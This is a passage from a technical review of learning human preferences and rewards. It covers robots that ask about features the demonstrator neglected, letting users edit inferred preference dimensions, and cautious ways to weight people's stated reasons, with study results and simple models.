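In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot, rather than the person, names a feature. The person first demonstrates to a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee. If the distance to a laptop hardly varies between demonstrations, the person was probably controlling it. If it varies widely, they may not care about it, or they may have been too busy keeping the mug upright to attend to it. To infer which features the person most likely neglected, the robot compares the variation in each feature with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator did or did not attend to it. It then asks for more demonstrations with a prompt such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop."

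Finally, the learner sets a noise parameter for each feature. It assumes that people attended to everything except the neglected feature in the first demonstrations and mainly to the named feature in the new ones.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers took the movements that the learned reward ranked highest and measured their true reward as a percentage of the range among the test movements. This score rose by 2.1 percentage points when the prompt named the neglected feature. It fell by 1.8 points when people simply gave more demonstrations, and by 1.6 points when they first watched the robot's current attempt.

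The improvement depended on modelling people's attention as well as asking the question. When the learner treated all demonstrations alike, the same explained demonstrations lowered the result by 1.7 points. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The question was still useful because it gave the learner a good reason to assume people had attended to the named feature. But the prompts in this study always named the right feature, and a robot working alone would sometimes name the wrong one.

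The wording also caused trouble, because naming a feature does not tell the person what to say or show about it. Merker and colleagues report that some participants took uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. The spread of distances was more than twice that of unguided demonstrations.

In a follow-up, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The learner keeps its inferences about well-demonstrated features, discards those about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near 0. It then picks the comparisons that reveal the most about the neglected features. Averaged over 20 simulated set-ups, this produced 13 per cent more reward than the standard method after 5 comparisons and 11 per cent more after 10.

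The researchers also had 12 people answer such comparisons with and without a sentence naming the uncertain feature. Both the new starting point and the sentence significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would predict. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer. However, participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

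In simulations where one feature was uncertain and the simulated person attended only to it, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The answers showed how much the feature counted but not how to balance it against the others. Similarly, if a program tells the tenant to look only at the balcony, their choice doesn't show how much rent they would pay for one. The researchers suggest directing the person's attention to more features once the learner has resolved its uncertainty about the first, but they have not yet tested this.

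### Letting people edit the result

People can also correct the learner's conclusions directly. In the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a language model wrote reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. Each participant made 20 choices. Without using any reasons from the participants, restricting the learner to these dimensions improved its predictions by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random dimensions.

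One group then confirmed or removed the system's guesses, which improved predictions for dilemmas but not for films. Another group could change each guess on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". Their edits improved predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Because the finer scale helped with films, poor self-knowledge cannot fully explain why the first group's changes did not. But for dilemmas, the finer scale helped less than confirming or removing guesses, so neither format is clearly better.

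The learner combined edits and choices by minimising

choice error + (λ/2) × (squared length of w) + (μ/2) × (squared distance between w and w̄)

where w is the list of inferred weights and w̄ the list that the edits suggest. A larger μ means more trust in the edits. For the dilemmas, values of μ between 0.01 and 1 nearly always worked best, which is less trust than the value of 2 that the researchers used during the experiment. The edits helped most when the learner had seen few choices, and the advantage shrank as choices accumulated.

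Participants preferred certain film profiles even though those profiles predicted their choices no better than the alternatives. A test of selection models should therefore score the learners on how well they predict new choices, not on whether people like the result.

### Using reasons cautiously

A designer who does not trust any selection model can give reasons less influence. Nayak and colleagues multiply the training penalty for mispredicted reasons by 0.2 and leave the penalty for mispredicted choices unchanged. In a Bayesian learner, raising the selection probability to a power below 1 has a similar effect. With a power of 0.25, four reasons count as one, so the 20 reasons that misled the learner about balconies by 4,000 to 1 would mislead it by only 8 to 1. If the learner also had one direct comparison between rent and balcony for each reason that named either, it would predict a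 64 per cent chance of taking the cheaper flat, compared with 49 per cent if reasons counted at full weight and a true figure of 73 per cent.

The learner could also ignore exactly how often people name each feature and use only the ranking, but the ranking can still be wrong. Rent contributes 1 more than the balcony, so the ranking is right only if tenants' habit of mentioning balconies multiplies the odds of that answer by less than 2.7. It would be safer to conclude only that the named feature favoured the chosen option. Most of the theories discussed so far support that conclusion, and it can at least show whether a passenger likes or dislikes speed.

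Another cautious step is to estimate how noisy the reasons are, using a calibration like the one Ghosal and colleagues used for other feedback. In simulation, they needed only five pieces of feedback on each of four rewards the learner already knew to get a useful estimate. They also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations through a deliberately difficult interface and answered easy comparisons. Fitting the noise level improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

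They also proved that when a person makes no mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever noise level the learner assumes. In that case, assuming too much noise only slows the learner down, so they recommend overestimating the noise rather than underestimating it.

But a noise parameter can't represent every bias. In their simulations, fitting it reduced the harm from short-sightedness but not from optimism. The bonus for balconies poses a similar problem. If a learner knows the tenant's true contributions and fits β to answers that contain the eightfold bonus, the best value is 0.47. At that value, the signed rule predicts "the rent" 35 per cent of the time and "the balcony" 22 per cent, while the real figures are 21 and 63 per cent. The fitted β captures the unreliability of the tenant's reasons but not their bias towards the balcony.

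### The case for keeping the simple rule

A more detailed model can lead to the opposite mistake. If tenants follow the signed rule but the learner corrects for an eightfold bonus, it will subtract 2.08 from the balcony's contribution of 1, get −1.08, and infer that the tenant dislikes balconies. This is worse than overestimating how much the tenant likes them.

Fitting the extra settings also requires data. Suppose a tenant explains ten choices between similar flats, and names the rent five times and the balcony five times. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two scores runs from about −1.2 to 1.2, which is wider than the true difference of 1 between the contributions. A learner could hardly estimate a separate naming habit for each feature and each person from so few answers. It could use the same β₂ and β₃ for everyone, but Kirfel and colleagues found that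 people differ in this too.

The simple rule may be good enough when a single feature decides most choices, or when all the features are about equally common and the person assumes the learner knows nothing. It is also adequate when the learner can collect many direct comparisons, which will correct its errors whatever reasons people give. The combined model is most likely to be worth the extra work when the learner has many reasons but few comparisons, and the same unusual features keep coming up.

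The simple rule is the combined model with β₂ and β₃ set to 0, so a designer does not have to choose between them in advance. Training can penalise nonzero values of β₂ and β₃, just as Wojtowicz and colleagues penalise weights that differ from what people's edits suggest. The learner then follows the simple rule until the reasons people give provide enough evidence against it.
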